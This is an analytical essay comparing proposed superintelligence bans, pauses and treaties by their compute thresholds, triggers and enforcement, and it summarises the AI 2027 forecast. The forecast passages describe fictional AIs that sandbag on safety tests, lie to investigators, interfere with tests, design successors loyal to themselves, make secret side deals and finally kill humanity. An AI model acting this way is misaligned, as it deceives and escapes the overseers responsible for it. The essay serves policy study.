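The closest thing to an official trigger is in an American bill. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence, becoming the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day.

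The bill combines a ban with a pause, and the two have different triggers. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version covers AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

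The ban depends on a definition that its sponsors have already changed. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president suggested that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the early wording, that claim could have come close to admitting that the ban covered the model. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, so a company could now argue that its model only matches people.

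A second part of the definition covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This closely resembles MIRI's wording and would be just as hard to confirm in time. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". This is roughly the MAIM red line, but enforced by prosecution instead of sabotage. Recklessly breaking the law could carry up to 20 years in prison. The new department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

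Other bills use different triggers. The AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Sanders's figure, according to a summary on the website Congress Docket. In March 2026 Sanders had proposed a cruder trigger in his bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Construction is far easier to see than a training run, and neighbors would report it. But the moratorium would leave existing data centers running, which could train larger models than any built so far.

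Congress has passed none of these bills. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave the September bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for a pause and a ban. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, because unfinished bills expire with the old one. They would also face opposition from President Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

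No government has adopted a trigger for stopping superintelligence in law or by treaty. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the subject, but the agreement doesn't limit what either country may build.

### How each ban would end

An exit condition raises the same problem as a trigger, since someone has to judge whether it has been met. The table compares the main plans and bills.

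| Plan or bill | What would end or relax it | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Unspecified |
| MIRI's draft | Years of success in alignment, controls on misuse, then a monitored joint project | In effect, the United States and China |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Slower automated research under the supervision of several states | In effect, every rival able to sabotage it |
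| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years without superintelligence | Anyone with a calendar |
| Aguirre's pause | Other countries' refusal to join, among other things | The American government |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place | The department |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Nothing | Congress, by repealing it |
| Data center moratorium | A law protecting the public from AI | Congress |

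The conditions that are easiest to check reveal the least about safety. Anyone can see that 20 years have passed or that a department has filled its posts, but neither fact shows that people can control a superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* treats its 20 years as time to build institutions and do research, and is presumably not meant to allow a race as soon as they end. A fully staffed department could also write weak rules, and the pause would still end.

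MIRI's conditions relate much more directly to the danger. Before anyone built a superintelligence, researchers would need years of success in alignment, the work of making AIs reliably pursue the goals people intend. Governments would also need ways to prevent misuse, and any superintelligence would be built in a joint project that they monitored. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. However, researchers would gain their experience on AIs small enough to be legal, and success with those might not carry over to a superintelligence.

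Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would both have to consent to any lasting relaxation of the limits, even though they are competitors. If American researchers solved alignment while Chinese laboratories were years behind, China would have a reason to call the evidence inadequate, and nobody could easily show that it was acting in bad faith. The United States could withdraw, but only by giving up the use of its chip clusters. A deadlock would therefore keep the ban in place, which the plan's drafters would prefer to lifting it mistakenly.

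Hendrycks and colleagues end *Superintelligence Strategy* by suggesting that, once deterrence has slowed the race, several states might supervise a cautious version of fully automated AI research, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits. This is the same activity that provokes sabotage at the beginning of their plan, but slower and under joint supervision. No one would formally certify the project as safe. It would go ahead if every state capable of wrecking it chose not to. A state might hold back because it was satisfied with the safeguards or because it had been promised a large enough share of the benefits.

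The statement gives the decision to scientists and the public, who have no formal say in either of those plans. They have no obvious way to make that decision. Many of the leading experts on advanced AI work for the companies that would profit if the ban ended, but a consensus that excluded them would be easy to attack as uninformed. Respondents to the 2025 poll most often wanted international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with national regulators close behind and AI companies fourth. A treaty could assign the decision to such a body, but the drafters would have to settle who appoints its members and how many dissenters would break a consensus.

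## What makes governments act in the scenario forecasts?

The plans and bills state when governments should act, while a scenario forecast is a guess about when they would, whether or not that would be wise. Delaney makes the same distinction within MAIM. The descriptive claim is that the United States won't develop superintelligence alone, because its rivals' threats or attacks will prevent it. The normative claim is that the safest course is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under that threat, and that people should try to bring this about. A forecast can be evidence against the descriptive claim but not the normative one.

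*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The two governments steal, sabotage and plan for war, but the United States still has superintelligence by December 2027 in one ending and April 2028 in the other. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the forecast, recommends neither ending. It promised to publish policy proposals separately and said they would be quite different.

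### From the first alarm to the leak

Kokotajlo and colleagues track the race with a multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer's research on algorithms goes with AI's help than without it. At a multiplier of 10, a developer makes ten months' worth of algorithmic progress in one month. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and added computation for the rest, so AI as a whole then advances about five times faster than normal.

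| Date in the story | Event | Multiplier | What officials know, and how | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China falls about six months behind | 1.5 | Party hawks warn China's leader about the race | China begins to nationalize AI research and plans to steal an American model |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 | OpenBrain briefs Washington; spies inside the company inform Beijing | Washington adds security rules to a defense contract; China steals Agent-2 |
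| February 2027 | OpenBrain discovers the theft | 3 | A monitoring AI flags the transfer, and the company tells the White House | American cyberattacks on DeepCent; both sides move forces around Taiwan |
| March to May 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders | 4 | The president sees an early version in a briefing | Security clearances for OpenBrain's staff |
| August 2027 | AIs dominate AI research, and the American lead looks likely to grow | 25 (China: 10) | Washington can see the pace; Beijing hears from its last spy | Tighter chip exports and plans to bomb Chinese data centers; China seeks a treaty |
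| September to October 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms human researchers and seems to be working against them | 50 | A whistleblower gives an internal memo to the *New York Times* | A joint government and company committee takes charge of OpenBrain |

China's theft of Agent-2 is the only event before October that leads to an attack. Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so Beijing has to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model. It waits, and the thieves then use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's parameters from 25 servers in under two hours. The US president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, but they do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections.

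None of the plans discussed so far makes theft a trigger for sabotage, although it has some advantages. A theft happens on a particular day, and in the scenario the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. A president who orders an attack in response doesn't have to prove that the other country's research has passed a threshold. But he learns little from the theft about the danger from his own country's AI, which was more advanced than the other country's.

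By contrast, the government barely responds when Agent-3 passes the best human coders in March. By May the president's advisers agree that artificial general intelligence is probably imminent, but they disagree about what that implies and focus on keeping secrets from China. In February they had already talked him out of nationalizing OpenBrain, arguing that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". MIRI predicts similar behavior in its critique of MAIM, saying that a government may let its companies continue because it fears that intervening would ruin its chance of winning.

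In AI 2027, the White House becomes alarmed only in August, five months after Agent-3 overtakes human coders. At the tenfold rate OpenBrain reaches in June, five months would bring about four years' worth of algorithmic progress. Officials had found it easy to dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed as the equivalent of hiring good assistants. Even in August, the American response is mostly preparation. Officials plan how to seize rival companies' chips, how to strike Chinese data centers and what to do if an AI goes rogue, and some diplomats sketch an arms control treaty.

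China's leaders see the same speed-up. Their country is only two months behind, but it has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power against America's 70 percent, and they expect the gap to widen. Some want to try another theft, and others urge action against Taiwan, whose factories make more than 80 percent of American AI chips. The widening gap also leads Beijing to approach American diplomats about arms control, but it fails to get a treaty because the United States has a reason to refuse one while its lead is growing.

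In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to the model, as though it had been holding back, and tools that read its internal activity pick up frequent thoughts about deception. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the company hesitates until a memo about them reaches the press in October. Congress then issues subpoenas, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits demanding a pause. The White House, already nervous about OpenBrain's power, sets up the Oversight Committee.

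### Two votes apart

The story splits into two endings when the ten-member committee votes. In one ending it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. The evidence is the same in both, so humanity's survival depends on how two members vote.

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the Americans could use their AI to overthrow his government, and his safety experts have also made him afraid of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's executives ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

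The two countries then spend 2028 building new weapons and don't make a deal until 2029, when they agree to end the buildup and replace their AIs with a single jointly designed system, Consensus-1, under international monitoring. But the two misaligned AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories. Outside experts question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and persuade the company to shut the system down. The replacement, Safer-1, has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. In response, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to transfer most of the computing power of five American rivals to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's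 share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent.

China considers going to war unless it gets a mutual slowdown. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but agree on none. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the technical checks, even though engineers on both sides think the checks could work.

Kokotajlo and colleagues review several such checks in an appendix. Switching off all the AI chips would be the simplest rule to verify, because inspectors would only have to confirm that they were off, but it would be extremely costly. Each side would also assume that the other had hidden some chips. A hidden cluster with 5 percent of a country's previous computing power could do research at roughly 5 percent of the previous speed, which might be tolerable for a while but would eventually give an advantage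 to the side that cheated more effectively. Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could instead report what the chips were doing. That would let approved research continue, and a small secret cluster would have trouble keeping up with the large monitored ones.

With no deal, both sides keep sabotaging each other. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by 25 percent in December and 40 percent by February. At 40 percent, three months of work takes five. This helps OpenBrain regain its lead but doesn't stop DeepCent. The president chooses to race, and OpenBrain builds superintelligence in April.

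In this ending, the two countries reach a deal in July 2028. Each agrees to run its own Consensus-1, an AI whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, on new chips that can run nothing else. They replace their old chips in stages over several months so that neither gains an advantage by quitting early. They don't need to find every old chip, because once most of a country's computing power runs treaty-bound AIs, those AIs will search for hidden data centers in that country.

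The terms solve a problem that human negotiators have just failed to solve. In June the Americans claim that DeepCent's model is misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its parameters. Beijing suspects a trick and instead runs a set of American tests on its own computers. The model passes, but the Americans wonder whether it interfered with the tests. The Americans are right that the model is misaligned. It bargains away China's interests in a secret side deal, and the Chinese government falls in 2030.

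In both endings, the governments reach a deal only after superintelligence exists, and the AIs work out the terms. A treaty like MIRI's would need the same two governments to agree years earlier, without AI help, when the leader in this story sees no reason to stop.

### Would the weaker side strike first?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a 2025 model of the same race by the team that later proposed the middle-power agreement, forecasts a more violent response. It assumes that governments fail to coordinate and that AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. Under these assumptions, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows until it can overpower everyone else. The race in the model ends in one of three ways: one side wins, everyone loses control of the AIs, or a country that has fallen behind attacks and starts a major war.

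If AI research is highly predictable or visible to rivals, the weaker country will at some point realize that waiting will only make its position worse. It is then likely to strike the leader's research program. The team doesn't tie this point to a date, a multiplier or a type of AI. The trigger is a government's conclusion about its own future, and two governments with the same intelligence reports could reach it at different times.

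Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that states can tell a data center serving consumers from one used in a bid for dominance. Finding only chatbots would reassure a rival, but finding a fleet of automated researchers might convince it that it had only weeks left to attack. Inspections are therefore safer if they begin before anyone has such a project, or if the states have already agreed on how to shut one down.

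In *AI 2027*, China comes close to meeting the model's conditions by August. It knows Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4, and it expects to fall further behind, but it doesn't attack. This may be because American investigators catch its last spy that month, so China loses its best view of OpenBrain just as the danger becomes clear. China may also hold back because attacking a nuclear power could be worse than losing the race. The modelers might reply that a government expecting total defeat would take that risk, but no country has ever faced this choice, so neither forecast has a close precedent.

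The model also predicts less about scenarios where AI progress levels off before AIs can automate research. Access to AI is then no longer the only deciding factor, and the model's designers consider the outcome much harder to predict.

### Evidence from tabletop exercises

People have tried out these choices in tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies and decide what to do as events unfold. According to a teaching guide to *AI 2027*, the forecast drew on about 25 of these exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the exercises with forcing them to be specific. The published story does not include a count of how often players attacked, signed a treaty or did nothing.

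In MIRI's critique, Abecassis describes games from two exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players sabotaged each other. He reports that sabotage slowed both sides, but that he had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development. He does not say how many games he is drawing on, and calls them "obviously a limited sample".

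The games and the story are also not fully independent evidence. In the story, sabotage slows DeepCent without stopping it, and Abecassis saw the same result in games that included the one based on *AI 2027*. If *AI 2027* underestimated the damage a missile strike does to a data center, the error could appear in both. Whoever runs a game decides how much damage each attack does, so the games can't show how much a real attack would do. They are probably better evidence of how people behave. They suggest that players under pressure are willing to attack a rival's project and to continue their own after being attacked, which counts against a plan that relies on the victim backing down.

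### How far to trust the forecast

*AI 2027* makes optimistic assumptions about what governments can find out. OpenBrain limits full knowledge of Agent-2 to about 200 employees and 50 officials, but several of them spy for China. The company willingly briefs the US government, because the executive branch is the only body that could stop it and might find out anyway. Foreign governments without well-placed spies know much less. Britain had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean release outside the company, so the British government still doesn't know about Agent-3 in May. Britain and other close allies get limited access to it only in August, when the US government wants their goodwill in case of a conflict.

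The main argument for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is only two months behind. That estimate is the most important piece of intelligence in the story and the least explained. DeepCent does its best work at a sealed site, and the story doesn't explain how the committee knows the size of the gap. If the gap were six months, the committee could pause for a long time without losing the lead. In practice, an intelligence agency might report a range that included both numbers, and each faction would cite the end that supported its position.

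The race ending also deserves more trust as a forecast than the other ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the other ending, they began at the same starting point and looked for the most likely way that people could stay in control. The July treaty is therefore part of the most plausible good outcome they could find, which may still be unlikely.

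Kokotajlo and colleagues point to Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster. In 2021, he got many things wrong but correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on AI chip exports. Only the second prediction was about governments. That one success is encouraging, but restricting a rival's imports is a much more ordinary step than bombing its data centers.

The dates are less certain than the month-by-month chapters suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story shows roughly the single most likely timeline, and that the authors' median date for artificial general intelligence was somewhat later. Lifland, one of the authors, said on the AXRP podcast episode *50* (August 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true but gives critics something specific to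 dispute.

One trend behind the dates has roughly held. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had found that the length of coding tasks AIs can complete was doubling every four months from 2024, compared with every seven months before that. *AI 2027* assumes that the doubling keeps getting faster. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At that rate the tasks become six to eight times longer each year, but the estimate doesn't show the further acceleration that *AI 2027* assumes.

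Kokotajlo and colleagues think the changes they place in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, the nine months between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence would become almost four years, and a five-month delay in Washington would matter much less. But the officials in the story take AI seriously only once its progress is too fast to ignore, so they might take longer to notice slower progress.

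## Where do the plans agree, and where would they judge the same project differently?

The triggers in the main plans differ in nearly every respect. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what prompts governments to act in *AI 2027*, which is a forecast rather than a plan.

| Plan | What officials observe | Level | Who judges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A rival's bid for dominance, above all fully automated AI research | None stated | Any rival state | Spying, then sabotage, up to missile strikes |
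| MIRI's draft | Training computation, chip clusters, kinds of research | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | Inspectors, then the United States and China | Complaint and sanctions, then attack |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Training computation; human-level AI | 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP | Each member, later an agency | Prohibition at home; report to the UN Security Council |
| ControlAI's brief | Training computation, data center speed, what an AI does | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second | A national regulator | Loss of license, deletion, prosecution |
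| Aguirre's caps | Computation in training and in use | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second | The American government first | A pause, then licensing, partly through the chips |
| Middle-power agreement | Dangerous AI research outside an inspection system | Agreed red lines | The members together | Export controls, up to isolation and self-defense |
| Statement on Superintelligence | "Development" of superintelligence | None | Unspecified | Unspecified |
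| *AI 2027* | Theft of a model, a rival's growing lead, a leaked memo | None | Leaders and their advisers | Cyberattacks, plans for airstrikes, an oversight committee |

### Four invented projects

The next table applies five of the plans to the same four invented projects. It leaves out the Statement on Superintelligence, which can't be used to judge any of them because it doesn't specify when development begins.

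| Project | MAIM | MIRI's draft | Miotti and Wasil | ControlAI's brief | Aguirre's caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a known data center, under human researchers | No clear answer | Forbidden (Article IV) | Forbidden (Article II) | Needs a license and a safety case | Allowed |
| Thousands of AI agents do AI research alone, with no large training run | Red line | Restricted if the research is of a listed kind (Article VIII) | Probably forbidden (Article II) | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
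| A laboratory spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP on post-training an older open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) | No response | Forbidden (Article IV) | Depends on the older model (Article II) | Needs a safety case | Allowed |
| A state hides 1,000 H100-equivalents | No clear answer | Violation (Article V) | Violation if the cluster is "large" (Article V) | Needs a license, but no rule between states | Below both caps |

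The company's training run would take about two months on 100,000 H100s. It would use 500 times the computation at which MIRI's draft and Miotti and Wasil's treaty both forbid training, but half the limit Aguirre suggests in his appendix, *Example implementation of a gate closure*. If the company went ahead without an exemption, Article II of MIRI's draft would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Under ControlAI's plan, a regulator could license the same run.

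MAIM is harder to apply. People are directing the research, so the run doesn't match Hendrycks's example of a red line, but any rival that thought the risk unacceptable might still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues could have used computation as a yardstick. In their chapter on keeping AI from terrorists, they call it the dominant factor in AI performance and cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computation behind a model and its scores on standard tests. A rival that read that chapter might well find 5 × 10^26 FLOP alarming, but the chapter on deterrence sets no threshold for computation.

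Several of these judgments reverse for the fleet of AI agents. Under MAIM, the fleet is the red line. Under MIRI's draft, the agents break no limit on computation, so inspectors would have to show that the agents were doing a kind of research listed in Article VIII. Inspectors could also use Article VII, which requires owners to switch off their chips when no one can verify that the chips aren't being used for something prohibited. The same article lets the Technical Body limit the speed of the connections between chips. That would hamper training, but agents that were already trained could carry on with their research, because running a finished model needs much less bandwidth than training one.

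Miotti and Wasil's draft would probably prohibit the fleet, but only incidentally. Article II bans the use of any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so agents above that threshold would be illegal whatever they were doing. For agents below it, officials would need to rely on another ban. The draft bans human-level AI, which it defines as matching people across many kinds of intellectual work, but a developer could argue that its agents do only AI research. The draft also bans "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, which may be broad enough to cover them. Its first article defines "algorithmic improvement", but the draft treats better algorithms only as a reason to lower the thresholds and does not forbid research into them.

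Aguirre's cap on computing speed might not stop the fleet even if officials counted all the agents together. Five thousand agents running on ten H100s each would use about 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, half his limit.

The post-training project, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, is by far the cheapest. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at about a million dollars, so this one would cost roughly $200,000, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in a little over two days. MIRI's draft still forbids it, as it does the company's much larger run, because it is twice the limit on post-training. If the laboratory had used the same amount of computation to train a new model, it would have needed only the inspectors' approval. The stricter limit on post-training makes sense because an older model already has the benefit of its earlier training, which may have used many times more computation than the laboratory is adding.

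Miotti and Wasil instead set thresholds on the computation "required to develop" a system, which suggests adding the earlier training to the new. An older model that took 3 × 10^23 FLOP would end up at 5 × 10^23 and face only regulation. One that took 9 × 10^23 would end up at 1.1 × 10^24, over the limit. If the older model had taken more than 10^24, the laboratory would have broken the treaty just by keeping a copy. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill also depends on the older model. A developer couldn't even briefly fine-tune a system trained with 10^25 operations or more, but could train a smaller one further as long as the total stayed below that level.

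The state with the hidden chips could break MIRI's top limit in 12 days but would need about 32 years to break Aguirre's. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, hiding a cluster of that size is a violation in itself, and other members could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. If the United States and China both agreed to the inspection, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site, though it would have a say in choosing the inspectors. The state could also have spread the chips over 63 buildings, with no more than 16 in each. Article V forbids splitting a cluster to evade the rules, but an inspector who found only one of the buildings would see nothing illegal there.

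If the state had never joined the agreement, it would have no duty to declare anything, but Article I allows only members to own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. So other countries would object to the cluster even if the state disclosed it publicly, though they would need credible evidence of an attempt at superintelligence before attacking it under Article XII.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty obliges members to report "large concentrations" of advanced chips but gives no number, and it refers disputes about its meaning to negotiation. ControlAI's brief would require a license for a data center with 1,000 H100s, which is ten times its speed threshold, but a government that wanted to hide chips from its rivals could license itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats undeclared data centers mainly as a smuggling problem and proposes inspections, fines, criminal charges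 and a ban on further shipments. These penalties suit a company that resells chips illegally. The paper leaves open whether a hidden cluster would justify sabotage when nobody knows what the chips are doing.

### Automated research as the shared fear

No project gets the same verdict under every plan. The fleet of agents comes closest, because even the authors whose rules cover it badly worry about it. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, so their limits on training are partly meant to prevent such a fleet. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body would test models trained within the limits, and the commentary suggests that it could also search their training data for signs that someone was preparing them for AI research. MIRI adds that governments would find it harder to verify a research ban if many people had AIs capable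 of such research. In *AI 2027*, too, the White House becomes alarmed only when AIs dominate AI research.

Automated research is a worry because it could produce all the other dangerous abilities, and do so faster than governments can respond. Those other abilities, such as designing a virus, are harmful in themselves.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who wrote the plans read and advise one another. Scher and colleagues cite Hendrycks's paper and thank Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, for feedback. Miotti and Wasil took some of their principles from the treaty by Tolga Bilge, who later wrote *A Narrow Path* with Miotti and two others. An error in one plan about how much automated research would speed up progress may therefore appear in all of them.

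The plans also agree less than their shared fear suggests. A programming assistant that found a faster way to train models might break both ControlAI's rule and MIRI's research ban, but it would not meet MAIM's trigger, which is full automation.

The deterrence plan and MIRI's treaty agree more about force. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Without a threat of force, they write, states will break their treaties. Scher and colleagues would probably agree. They describe the protective actions in their draft treaty as a "deterrence regime" that is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and say they spelled it out so that everyone would understand the incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues' criticism of a voluntary moratorium therefore doesn't apply to a treaty with inspectors and a clause on airstrikes.

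Both plans also require governments to know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to obtain a license that identifies each advanced chip, its recipient and any planned transfer, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers. A government with this licensing system would already have much of the register that MIRI's Article V requires, at least for chips sold after licensing began.

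### Early or late

The plans' main disagreement about the large training run is over timing. Scher and colleagues would stop it years before they expect anything catastrophic. In 2025 they cited independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, so a ban that year would have come three to eight years before those dates. They want this margin partly so that governments don't have to control AI use as well as training.

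The two sides give almost the same estimate of how quickly events would move, although Hendrycks is more willing to wait. Scher and colleagues think that automated research could produce substantially superhuman AI within "months or a few years", while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. They disagree about whether that is long enough to detect the research, argue about it and stop it. In three years, rivals could try sabotage, see whether it had worked and try something else, but in three months they might get only one attempt.

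MIRI admits that an early limit, if set too low, would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and no one would ever find out how much of the loss was unnecessary. Acting late postpones that loss but relies on rivals noticing the right moment. MIRI's choice to act early is easier to defend if superintelligence would kill everyone, as its researchers believe, because no amount of lost value compares with that. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or that AI will soon cure major diseases, could reasonably prefer to act later.

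### Numbers or judgment

Two of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review have almost the same design, but one sets its thresholds in FLOP and the other by level of risk. Bilge would leave development above 10^23 FLOP to an international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would also have an international laboratory, for models whose risk is more than "tolerable", and would prohibit those whose risk is "unacceptable" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

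Under Bilge's treaty, an official could rule on the large training run by arithmetic alone, since it is 20 times over the limit, whereas the other proposal would require someone to assess a model that doesn't exist yet. The post-training project is also over Bilge's lower threshold, even if the laboratory only wants to improve an old model's Portuguese, but an assessor under the other proposal would probably allow it. A threshold on training computation would not cover the agents at all, though an assessor who knew about them would surely object.

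Numerical thresholds therefore fail in predictable ways, and negotiators can write extra rules for the cases they expect to miss. Judgment can handle unexpected cases, but the parties may never agree on a ruling. Most of the more detailed drafts combine the two. Even Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which relies heavily on thresholds, lets members add national rules based on test scores or particular dangerous abilities.

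### Whose rules, and who enforces them

A treaty restrains the states that sign it, but under MAIM only a state's rivals restrain it. The United States could object to a fleet of automated researchers in China while hoping to run one itself, without contradicting the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues want their strategy to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront of AI as well as prevent a disaster.

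The treaties are more even-handed, although MIRI's draft has exceptions. If India hid 1,000 chips, the United States and China could order an inspection over its objections, but China could veto an inspection if it hid the chips itself. The draft also allows less intrusive monitoring of military and intelligence sites, with more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might consider this unfair. Miotti and Wasil ban civilian and military systems on the same terms and give no member a veto over the rules, but complaints would go to the Security Council, where five members have vetoes.

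The plans also disagree about who should decide. *Taking control* (2023), the companion paper to Miotti and Wasil's treaty, would have an international consortium set and update the moratorium threshold. The middle powers would act together. Under MAIM, one alarmed government can decide alone. MIRI's draft also allows this in an emergency, when any member may attack first and have the Executive Council review its decision afterward. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The treaty body has the most influence before a crisis, when it decides which training runs may go ahead and collects the evidence that members would use to justify an attack.

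### Limits the industry has already passed

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much computation developers use to train their models, and Scher and colleagues relied on its 2025 figures. The table compares three of those models with the limits.

| Model | Training computation | Multiple of MIRI's Strict Threshold | Share of ControlAI's and the EU's 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 | 30% |
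| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 | 50% |

All three are open-weight models that were near the frontier but not the largest of their time. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and about 30 with more than 10^25.

There are no comparable estimates for the closed models of 2026, because their developers keep the parameters secret. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so the leading models of 2026 have almost certainly far exceeded MIRI's limit. The public doesn't know whether any of them has reached 10^27 FLOP, the cap in Aguirre's example, which may be the only training cap among these plans that the industry hasn't already exceeded. The European Commission may know more, since developers have to notify it when a model passes 10^25 FLOP.

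A training compute threshold can't work as a warning sign if many developers have already crossed it. If China had announced in 2025 that it would treat any training run above 10^24 FLOP as a bid for superintelligence, it would have been accusing dozens of developers, including its own. Such a threshold becomes informative only after a treaty takes effect and ordinary companies stop training above it, because anyone who continues then stands out.

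The starting date would also matter. Under MIRI's draft, a company could keep using a model it finished training the day before the agreement took effect, but would be presumed to be seeking superintelligence if it trained an identical one the day after. Companies that saw the date coming would have a strong incentive to complete their largest runs first, so the models still in use could be considerably more capable than those that existed when the negotiators chose the limit.

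MIRI sets its limit below the frontier to prevent superintelligence, not to stop all improvement on today's AI. It notes that some people might want to stop all improvement, for example because they fear for jobs, and that they would choose a limit low enough to prevent any new model from surpassing the old ones. MIRI hopes that the dangerous level is somewhat above the best existing models, but it doesn't know how far above, and it sees signs that the distance may be short. For instance, companies have said that they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological weapons.

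Scher and colleagues cite two arms control treaties as precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships each navy had to scrap, and the signatories exchanged inventories of their largest ships. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years to check compliance.

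These treaties show that great powers will give up weapons they have already paid for if their rivals do the same and they can verify it. They are a less helpful guide to how an AI limit would work, because both reduced an existing stock of objects. Among the AI plans, the closest equivalent is Miotti and Wasil's proposed ban on possessing large models, whereas MIRI's plan would leave existing models in place and restrict what anyone may build next.

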